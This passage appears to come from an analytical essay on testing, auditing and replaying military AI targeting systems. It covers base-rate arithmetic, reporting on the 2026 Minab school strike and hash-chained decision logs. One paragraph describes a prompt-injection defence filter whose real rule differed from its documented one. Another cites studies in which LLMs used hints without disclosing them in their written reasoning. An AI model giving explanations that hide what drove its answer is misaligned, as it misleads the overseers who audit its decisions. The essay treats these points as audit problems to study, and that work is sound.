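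A missile that lands where the planners aimed it counts as a hit even if the building was a school. To learn whether the software was right to nominate the building as a target, someone has to recheck the intelligence behind the nomination. Armies also have more reason to investigate places they struck than places they left alone, so their records may show how often nominations were wrong but not how many real targets the software missed.

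For a plan there is often no decisive fact, which is why Pfaff treats plans as mysteries and not as puzzles.

### Frozen tests and changing conditions

Suppose a supplier delivers a new version of the classifier. The testers have a fixed set of 1,000 images and labels, and the old version classified 940 of the images correctly. They run the new version on the same hardware and software, with the same threshold of 0.80, and it classifies 955 correctly. If the system is deterministic, only the weights differ between the two tests, so the new weights caused the whole gain. If the threshold had changed too, the testers could not tell which change raised the score. If the output varied between runs, part of the gain might be chance, and the testers would have to run each version several times to measure how much its score varies.

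The testers can also compare the versions image by image. Suppose the new version corrects 25 old mistakes and makes ten new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so the new version is probably better on images like these. The testers can then check whether the ten images it newly gets wrong have something in common, such as snow.

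A model that did better in testing may not do better on the images that drones take next month. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) notes that software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper also cites models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

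An army can tell a change in the system from a change in the world by scoring the classifier each month on both the frozen set and a fresh sample of recent images that patrols or other sensors have checked. A deterministic classifier with a fixed configuration must get the same score on the frozen set every month, so any difference means someone has altered the system. If the frozen-set score stays at 955 while the score on fresh images falls from 95 to 88 percent, the likely cause is a change in the vehicles, the weather or the enemy's camouflage.

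*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* calls for both configuration management for the model and continuous monitoring once it is in use. Monitoring takes far more effort, because someone has to find out what each new vehicle was, possibly under fire.

### Base rates

An officer can know a classifier's test results and still misjudge what an alert means. Testers usually give two figures. Sensitivity is the share of launchers that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other vehicles that it leaves alone. Suppose both are 95 percent, and 1 percent of the vehicles in a district are launchers. That 1 percent is the base rate. For 10,000 vehicles, the results are:

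| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or about 16 percent, are correct. With sensitivity s, specificity t and base rate b, the general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = sb / (sb + (1 − t)(1 − b))

Overall accuracy is misleading here. The classifier labels 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but software that never flagged anything would label 9,900 correctly.

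Rerunning an image does not change the 16 percent, because a deterministic classifier repeats its false alerts as well as its correct ones. If the classifier varied at random, averaging several runs could cancel out the random part of its errors, but not the part caused by the vehicle's appearance.

An independent source can add information. Suppose a second sensor has the same sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are independent of the first one's. It would flag about 90 launchers and 25 other vehicles among the 590 that the first sensor flagged, so about 78 percent of the vehicles that both sensors flag would be launchers.

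When launchers are rare, improving specificity also raises the share of correct alerts much more than improving sensitivity does. A classifier that found every launcher would add only five correct alerts and leave all 495 false ones. Raising specificity to 99.5 percent would cut false alerts to about 50, and about two in three alerts would be correct.

An army in the field rarely knows the base rate, but it can check a random sample of alerts to estimate the share that are launchers, which is the figure the officer needs. Finding the classifier's misses is harder because only one in 1,882 unflagged vehicles is a launcher.

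### Combat models and machine-made plans

Estimating a system's error rate requires many similar cases with known outcomes, and wars supply few of them. Probasco and colleagues reviewed mainly American decision-support systems and the tasks that officials and companies proposed for them, from mapping forces to forecasting whether a plan would succeed. They suggest that commanders ask whether a system's scope is clear, whether its training data supports its conclusions, and how well people and the system work together. They also note that even the weather, which follows well-understood physical laws and is observed in great detail, can be reliably predicted only about a week ahead.

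Citing 2022 work by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada, Probasco and colleagues also report that few of the tactical or operational models armies already used have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. Commanders receive the unvalidated models anyway. Engineers can check a model of a shell's flight by firing shells and measuring where they land. To check a model of a brigade's attack, they need records of real attacks, which are few and differ in many ways.

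This finding is a problem for advocates of determinism, because a combat model made of fixed equations can give the same forecast on every run without anyone knowing whether the forecast is accurate. It is equally a problem for advocates of tested error rates, who need to know outcomes to count errors. CSET recommends that armies regularly certify units that use decision-support systems and document both software flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps. Over several years this would produce some of the missing evidence, but only about errors that someone noticed.

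Testers who have no outcomes to check against can ask experienced officers to grade the plans. The U.S. Air Force's DASH trials in 2025 included machine-made plans, and reports differed on how many of them were viable. The number judged viable depends on the graders and their criteria, so it can vary even for the same set of plans.

Suppose three officers grade every plan, and each independently accepts 80 percent of them. If a plan needs only one acceptance to count as viable, 99 percent pass. If it needs two, 90 percent pass, and if it needs all three, 51 percent pass.

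The result also depends on whether the testers count plans or problems. If the software offers four plans for each problem and each plan independently has a 50 percent chance of being viable, about 94 percent of problems will have at least one viable plan. Testers could correctly report either 50 percent or 94 percent, but an officer would still have to work out which plans were viable.

Graders may also score a plan higher or lower if they know a machine wrote it. A fair trial would mix in plans from human staffs and hide the source of each. Even then, a rating of "viable" may mean only that the force has the time, fuel and weapons to carry out the plan, not that the plan would defeat the enemy.

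If a planning aid always gives the same plan for the same problem, one set of grades applies every time that problem comes up again. An aid that writes a new plan each time gives the commander a plan that nobody has graded.

### AI in the campaign against Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the U.S. air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that U.S. and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

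Accounts differ on how much of the target selection AI did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them.

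Part of the conflict may come from the word "generate". Ranking a thousand entries that analysts compiled over many years is a different task from finding a thousand new targets, and it is unclear how much of each the software did. To validate the software, testers would score a list of new targets by how many were real, but a ranking of old entries can be excellent even if some are out of date.

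If only 1 percent of the 13,000 strikes relied on outdated information, that would be 130 strikes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. He said a military that does not assess the effects cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

### The strike on the Minab school

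On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Cohen. Four months later there was still no complete list of the dead, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB.

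Some of the evidence about who fired is public. Just Security describes a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next to the school that day, and photographs of missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile. Officials have told several news organisations that a preliminary military inquiry found U.S. forces probably responsible. President Trump said in June that he didn't think "it was us", but in July he accepted that a U.S. mistake or old intelligence was possible.

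The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that the building was inside the compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. According to Just Security, the preliminary inquiry's main finding was that the DIA's coding of the target was out of date. Washington Post reporting carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

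In 2019, a U.S. intelligence analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database. The database at the centre of the system, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

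The correct answer therefore existed, but not in the official database. Testers who used that database as their ground truth would have wrongly marked the nomination of this building as correct.

### What the inquiries and the hearing established

An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April. On 19 May, Central Command's chief said the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings. Almost everything known about them comes from anonymous officials, whose accounts outsiders cannot check against the report.

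The accounts agree that the target data was stale but are less clear about the human checks. Albergotti writes that the compound was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades and that military lawyers reviewed. People would normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw anything odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked. The Decoder mentions another check, an optional "target vetting" of the underlying intelligence, and it is also unclear whether Central Command used it.

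Cohen's sources make the more serious claim that, in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, places the warnings inside the Pentagon's target-development platform.

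Accounts of AI's role changed during the year. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and thought AI probably would not have made this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, old images and too much trust in AI, according to the Russian newspaper Ведомости's *Bloomberg* (2026).

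The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) cites U.S. media reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind a target. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

The March and September accounts can both be true. Software that did not choose the school could still have contributed to the strike if people skipped a check because they believed the software had done it. The September account is harder to reconcile with Cohen's, because staff who were relying on Maven to warn them were probably not the commanders who had seen warnings and gone ahead anyway. Different people may have used different systems, but only the unreleased report could settle this.

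The military also postponed its own check on the intelligence. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the third phase of the battle damage assessment, which almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A U.S. official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interview findings, so commanders who were still ordering strikes could not learn from them.

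Congress added little evidence about the strike itself. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for a hearing on 16 September, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. This is expert opinion about military AI in general. The hearing had no witness from Central Command who could explain how the school got onto the target list or who had checked it.

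Claims that the strike broke the law remain allegations. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues, based on press reports of the preliminary inquiry, that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International USA calls the strike unlawful. If commanders did bypass warnings, the argument about precautions becomes much stronger, because they could have rechecked the target and chose not to.

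### Whether deterministic processing would have helped

Deterministic software would probably not have saved the school. A deterministic pathway would have produced a wrong result from the outdated target entry, just as it did from the outdated fuel record in the river-crossing example. None of the reported failures involved an output that changed from run to run. The War College team's axiomatic system would at least have identified the entry it used, but if Cohen's sources are right, commanders already had warnings about old data.

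A deterministic age limit, like the one suggested for fuel records, might have prevented the strike when a warning did not. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images in this case were seven years old, so software that blocked any target whose latest image was more than a year old would have stopped the strike. But a rule based on the date of the last review might have allowed it, because people had reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

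Commanders would also have wanted a way to override such a rule, but an override would have made it another warning they could bypass. Without one, the rule would have held back every target with old images on the first day, including real military bases, unless analysts had updated the images beforehand.

Software could also have compared each target's location with public maps and business listings and sent any conflict to a person. Albergotti notes that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. A simple lookup could do much of this work deterministically. An LLM could also read websites in Persian, and variation in its wording would do no harm as long as it found the school. If it missed the school on one run in ten and the misses were independent, three runs would all miss it one time in a thousand.

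Testers could have checked the target list without examining any AI. If 2 percent of its 1,000 entries were out of date, comparing a random sample of 150 with recent images would reveal at least one bad entry about 95 percent of the time, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound. Commanders would then know that the list was unsafe, but not which of the other 850 entries were wrong. They would have to order a recheck of the rest under the same pressure to supply targets quickly.

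## How replay supports explanation and audit

One open question about the Minab strike is whether commanders saw warnings about old intelligence and went ahead anyway. A good log could settle that, but investigators would have to replay the decision with newer images to find out whether those images would have kept the school off the target list.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against predefined standards, and distinguishes auditability from explainability. An army can therefore audit a neural network that nobody can explain, as long as it keeps the right records.

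### A recorded pathway for the drone image

Engineers could build a deterministic pathway around the classifier in the drone example as follows:

1. The software saves the image with the drone's identity, the time, the position and the height. Each item gets an ID and a link to its source.
2. It records the exact version of the weights, the serving software, the settings and the processor type. The engineers have already made the classifier's arithmetic repeatable on that equipment.
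3. It stores the score with all its digits, in this case 0.8312.
4. It applies the written rule, "flag every score above 0.80", and records the rule's version and who approved it.
5. The officer enters what she thinks the vehicle is before she sees the score. The software then shows her the alert and saves what was on the screen, any warnings she dismisses, her decision and her reason.
6. The software seals the record so that nobody can change it later without leaving evidence.

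The first four steps make up the deterministic pathway. The officer's own view in step 5 is useful only if the software also sends her some images that the classifier did not flag. Otherwise she will know that it flagged every image she sees.

A prototype called Welder's Arc already uses links like those in step 1. It assesses whether objects in orbit are hostile and recommends responses, but the operator sees only the recommendation, not the chain of algorithms behind it. *Data and Decision Traceability for the Welder's Arc* (Latif, Pratti and Bagchi, 2025) describes a shared channel to which each algorithm sends its results. Every message carries its own ID and the IDs of the messages it drew on, so an engineer can follow a recommendation back to the original sensor data. In February 2025 the team still had to connect all the algorithms to the channel, and the paper reports no audit of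 a real error.

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, notes that such a scheme works only if every algorithm uses the channel. He compared more than 25 existing log formats and found none that combined the model's output, the rules, the links to other systems and the human decision in one record. His format combines all four, but he assessed its feasibility from published benchmarks of other logging systems and did not run it at scale.

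In step 2, the software should read the version and settings from the running system, because documentation can be wrong. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes an audit of a security filter for AI agents in which the documented decision rule was not the one in force. The actual rule blocked some of the first 48 requests and none of the later ones, so identical requests got different results depending on when they arrived. This was discovered only because the output for each request had been kept and the test data happened to contain duplicates.

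### Sealing the log

The software seals the log with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing one pixel of the image gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to make another file with the same one. In a hash chain, the software computes each hash from the new record and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

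Here rᵢ is record i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If someone changes the score in record 50 from 0.83 to 0.93, the record no longer matches its hash. To hide the change, they would have to recompute that hash and every later one.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a small software library that works this way. The library detected every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials and took tens of microseconds per record. The detection result follows from the mathematics of hash chains, so the speed is the more useful finding.

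A hash chain protects only the records in it. The chain in *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy filter for screen-sharing assistants, passes its own check even if the log is empty or someone has deleted the last records. An administrator who controls the whole log can also rewrite it and recompute every hash. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), auditors can detect this only if someone has stored an earlier hash outside the administrator's control. For example, a headquarters could send its latest hash to an inspector general every hour.

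Missing records are harder to detect. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that auditors need a second record that the system under audit doesn't write. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The mail gateway logs the delivery of an email, but the authorisation server has no approval for it, and this single email disproves the claim.

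An army could check the claim "an officer approved every strike in March" in the same way, by comparing headquarters' approvals with the weapon releases that each aircraft's own computer recorded. One release without an approval would disprove the claim if the approval log was complete. To support the claim, auditors would need a complete list of releases and an approval for each. If part of the approval log were lost and they found no clear violation elsewhere, they would have to call the claim undecidable.

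### An audit of the tanker alert

Suppose the officer orders a strike on the vehicle and a patrol later finds the wreck of a fuel tanker. An investigator checks that the hashes in the record match the stored image and weights. She then reruns the model on the image and gets 0.8312, the original score. If she had got 0.79, she would have to find out what was different about her set-up before she could trust any further test.

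She now changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | Yes |
| Previous version of the weights | 0.82 | Yes |
| Tree shadow painted out | 0.81 | Yes |
| Threshold raised to 0.85 | 0.83 | No |
| Drone's height corrected | 0.58 | No |

The last test reveals an error. The software uses the drone's height to estimate the size of each vehicle before the classifier scores it. The record gives a height of 1,500 metres and links it to a sensor that measures height above sea level. The ground there is 300 metres above sea level, so the drone was 1,200 metres above the vehicle. The software therefore estimated that a ten-metre tanker was 12.5 metres long.

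Raising the threshold would also have prevented the alert, so the investigator cannot decide from replay alone which change to recommend. She can run the stored test images with the stricter threshold and count how many real launchers the system misses. Correcting the height removes a factual error, but she should rerun the test images after that change too.

She can also search the log for every other image from high ground and replay those with the correct height. This could uncover false alerts that nobody has complained about and launchers that the software missed.

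An investigator who changes one thing at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the wrong height and an image-sharpening filter are each enough to push a vehicle's score above 0.80. Correcting only one leaves the alert in place, so she may wrongly conclude that neither matters. She would have to test pairs of changes, and ten possible causes make 45 pairs.

The investigator cannot replay the officer's decision. The record might show that she first entered "truck, unsure" and ordered the strike 40 seconds after the alert appeared. That would suggest, but not prove, that the alert influenced her. Asking her to decide again would not help because she now knows the answer. A better test would be to show the image to 40 other officers, 20 with the alert and 20 without it. The results would estimate how the alert affects officers in general, but they could not establish what this officer would have done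 without it.

### Questions that need no replay

Many questions in an investigation are about what happened, and investigators can answer them from a log even if the system can never run again. A log can show which image the officer saw, how old the image was, which rule applied, and who approved the strike and when. Zhao points out that no log can show what the person who approved an action understood.

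What an auditor can learn from a log depends on what its designers chose to record. *Brain API* (2026), which presents a control system for AI agents, compares two kinds of log on six audit questions. An auditor could answer only two of them from a conventional log, which holds one proposal and one verdict, but all six from the system's own record. The six include which alternatives the system considered and whether its choice can be reproduced from the record. The system's designers chose the questions, so the perfect score is not surprising, but the lack of alternatives in a conventional log is a real problem for planning aids. A board that sees only the northern crossing plan can't tell whether the software also produced a safer plan and ranked it lower.

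A log is also only as accurate as the data that enters it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* makes this point about fraud detection, where a stale record can lower a risky payment's score so that nobody reviews it. The log of that payment looks the same as the log of a harmless one. Similarly, when a military system misses a launcher, the record looks like one for an ordinary truck.

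### Replaying an LLM agent

Replay is harder when an LLM does part of the work. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) warns that an auditor who reruns a decision and gets a different answer may be unable to tell whether random sampling, a new model version or a changed input caused the difference.

One solution is to save the model's responses. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each response under a hash of the full request. During a replay, it looks up the stored response instead of calling the model, so the rest of the software receives the same input as the first time. If an investigator changes the request, the hash no longer matches any stored response. An investigator can therefore use saved responses to see what the agent did with an outdated fuel report, but not what the model would have written given a current one.

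The investigator needs the model for that. If she can run the same version but can't repeat its output exactly, she can sample it many times. Suppose an LLM recommends a strike in 60 of 100 runs with an old intelligence report and in 20 of 100 without it. The report makes the recommendation more likely. Of every 60 recommendations made with the report, at most 20 would have occurred without it, so at least two thirds depended on it. This ignores sampling error, and she still can't tell whether the original decision depended on the report.

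Resampling a multi-step agent can also mislead her. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial agent that takes four steps. The first three are coin tosses, and of these only the second, which represents a lookup, affects the outcome. The fourth step copies the lookup result nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth steps, and in the original run it was 1.

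If an investigator redraws the first step and reruns the rest with fresh random numbers, the average outcome falls to 0.5. It falls to the same value if she redraws the lookup instead. The useless first step therefore appears to matter as much as the lookup, which decided the outcome, because rerunning everything after the first step also redraws the lookup.

Mahale's remedy is to reuse the original random numbers for every later step. Redrawing the first step then has no effect, while redrawing the lookup still lowers the average by 0.5. However, on about one run in ten, the lookup's effect is also exactly zero, because its direct effect and its effect through the fourth step cancel out.

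Investigators can replay a decision only if engineers planned for it. Mahale proposes that each random number depend only on the decision's ID, the step and the rerun number, not on the order in which the software draws the numbers. This takes no extra work at the design stage, but engineers cannot add it after the event. Mahale checked the calculations on artificial examples, and no supplier has yet tried the full list of proposed records.

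### Three kinds of explanation

A rule trace lists the facts and rules that led to a result. For example, it might show that a vehicle's score of 0.83 exceeded the 0.80 threshold and triggered an alert. It reflects the actual computation as long as the software writes the trace while applying the rule. But it explains only the last step and doesn't show an officer why the network gave the vehicle that score.

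An after-the-fact estimate tries to fill that gap by showing which inputs mattered. For an image, it is often a heat map that highlights the most important areas, such as the tanker's cylinder. These estimates describe a network's behavior only roughly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's score among its inputs. It compared SHAP's estimates for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlation was only 0.26 to 0.28 for how much each feature mattered, and there was no significant correlation for whether a feature pushed the result up or down.

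There is no single accepted way to test such estimates. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), different measures of how well an explanation reflects a model's behaviour give conflicting results, so a supplier could choose the measure that favours its product.

Replay gives an investigator a more direct check. If the heat map highlights the cylinder, she can paint the cylinder out of the image and run the classifier again. If the score falls only from 0.83 to 0.81, but painting out the wheels lowers it to 0.60, the heat map was misleading for this image. She has to interpret the scores carefully, because a vehicle with no wheels is unlike anything in the training data and the classifier may be responding to the strangeness of the picture.

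LLMs can write their own explanations, which are the least trustworthy kind even though they are the easiest to read. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added hints to questions. The models often used the hints to answer but didn't mention them in their written reasoning, and newer reasoning models did this too.

These explanations still contain some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how an LLM would behave, with and without its explanation. The explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits to a text would change their decision. Larger models were right more often. But one style of prompt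 made the explanations look more like human reasoning while making them less faithful, so a convincing explanation may be inaccurate.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that current faithfulness tests do not account for variation between runs, which makes their results less clear, as it does for robustness tests.

An investigator can use replay to test an LLM's rationale as a hypothesis. If a planning aid's stated reason for choosing the northern ford is that the southern bridge was damaged, she can delete the damage report and run the request again. If the aid still chooses the northern ford, the report was not necessary for the choice. The log should include the rationale even if it turns out to be false, because an officer may have relied on it.

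### Two proposals from 2026

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, also by Solozobov, compares how much audit evidence different kinds of system produce by design. It covers six kinds of evidence, including the inputs, the decision logic and any human override, and gives each type of system the share that it provides without extra equipment:

| Type of system | Share of evidence |
|---|---|
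| Written rules | 0.83 |
| Learned model with written rules | 0.50 |
| Learned model with human review | 0.17 |
| Multi-agent LLM system | 0 |

The drone software, with its classifier and threshold, is closest to the second type. The paper points out that the records needed to replay such a decision may not be enough to judge it. In its example, a payment scores 0.72, below the review threshold of 0.75, and later proves fraudulent. A replay confirms the score, but to judge the decision, an auditor also has to know why the threshold was 0.75 and whether it suited that kind of payment.

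These shares come from the author's own analysis, not a test. The four types keep the same order under the paper's alternative scoring scheme, but nobody has measured whether investigators solve more cases with the higher-ranked systems. The zero for LLM agents also looks too low for some systems. The paper counts a classifier's decision logic as available evidence because its weights are fixed and its output is reproducible, and an LLM on an army's own deterministic server would meet the same condition.

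Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, begin from the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its models. They argue that a supplier can shape military decisions by building in refusals, changing the model or withdrawing it. Their design keeps commercial models but surrounds them with layers that the state controls:

1. Software records where each piece of data came from and how uncertain it is.
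2. One or more replaceable models analyse the data.
3. State-owned software decides which model handles a task and what happens if it fails.
4. Further checks apply the state's own rules and send difficult cases to a person.
5. An authorised person approves any action with serious consequences.
6. A log records the model version, the prompts, the rules applied and the human decisions.

The design is useful for an army that can't inspect its suppliers' models, because the rules and the log can be deterministic even if the models are not. But Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and do not test it. They also withhold their internal methods as trade secrets, which makes the argument hard for anyone else to test. They leave it to future research to measure whether audit records survive a change of supplier.

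Under this design, a headquarters can keep running by replacing a supplier's model, but an investigator still needs the old model to replay last year's decision. The state's checks can block a bad recommendation, but they can't add a safer option that the model left out.

### Storage, secrecy and retired models

Full records take up space. If drones photograph 10,000 vehicles a day at five megabytes an image, the images alone come to about 18 terabytes a year. An army could afford to store that, though video would take far more space. Solozobov's format reduces storage by keeping full evidence only for high-stakes decisions, partial records for a sample, and basic data for the rest. But when the software misses a launcher, the decision looks unimportant at the time, so it may keep only the basic data. An army could keep every image for a month and a random sample for longer.

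LLMs can need much more storage. Mahale requires keeping the probabilities from which the model drew each token. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes for each probability, a 1,000-token answer would take 200 megabytes. An army that can rerun the model exactly could recompute the probabilities when needed instead of storing them.

Records also have to be kept long enough for investigators to use them. The EU's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, requires companies to keep technical documents for ten years but logs for only six months. Under a six-month rule, the logs of the Minab strike could have been deleted at the end of August 2026, before the Pentagon had published any findings.

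Classified data limits who can perform an audit, but outsiders can still check part of it. An army can publish the hashes of its records and keep the records secret. If it later shows a record to a court or a parliamentary committee, they can confirm that nobody has changed the record since its hash was published. *Pollard* (2026) uses this approach for research results that depend on private data. Short entries need a secret random number added before hashing. Otherwise an outsider could compute the hashes of "approved" and "rejected" and see which one matches.

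The army may also want to delete sensitive contents after some time. In *aiAuthZ*, an operator can erase them and still verify the chain, because each hash covers a fingerprint of the contents rather than the contents themselves. But nobody can replay a decision after its inputs are erased.

Vendor secrecy hinders replay less than it hinders explanation, because an investigator can rerun a decision without reading the model's weights. A supplier could give the army a sealed copy of the model or let a cleared auditor rerun decisions on the supplier's servers. The army has to secure this access in the contract, since it has little leverage over the supplier after an accident. It may have even less over an ally. The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, describes a commander with ninety seconds to act on a recommendation from a partner's model that she cannot fully audit.

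Retired models will become a common problem if the Pentagon replaces its models as often as its 2026 strategy requires. Storing them takes little space. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so 12 versions a year would need less than two terabytes. Keeping the matching software and processors is harder, and a hosted model may become unavailable when the vendor stops offering it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats rerunning a hosted model a month later as a new experiment and does not promise an exact replay. The log and the saved responses would still show what the model recommended, but not how it would have responded to better data.

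### A precise rule and a poor score

A recorded rule can make a weak judgment look authoritative. The entry "Rule 7, version 3: score 0.83 exceeds 0.80" looks as exact as a fuel calculation, but only about 16 percent of the classifier's alerts were correct in the earlier district where 1 percent of vehicles were launchers. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that automation bias, the over-trust in machines that also worries Pfaff, can worsen human judgment when AI supports a decision.

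In Solozobov's paper, adding a written rule to a learned model can raise the share of available evidence from 0.17 to 0.50 without making any score more accurate. Solozobov cautions that this share is not a measure of how well anyone governs the system, but a procurement official could easily mistake it for one.

Designers can reduce the problem by showing the officer, next to the score, how often similar alerts were correct, for example "about one in six was a launcher". The log should also store that figure so a board can see what she knew. If nobody has checked enough alerts to estimate it, the screen should show that the figure is unknown.
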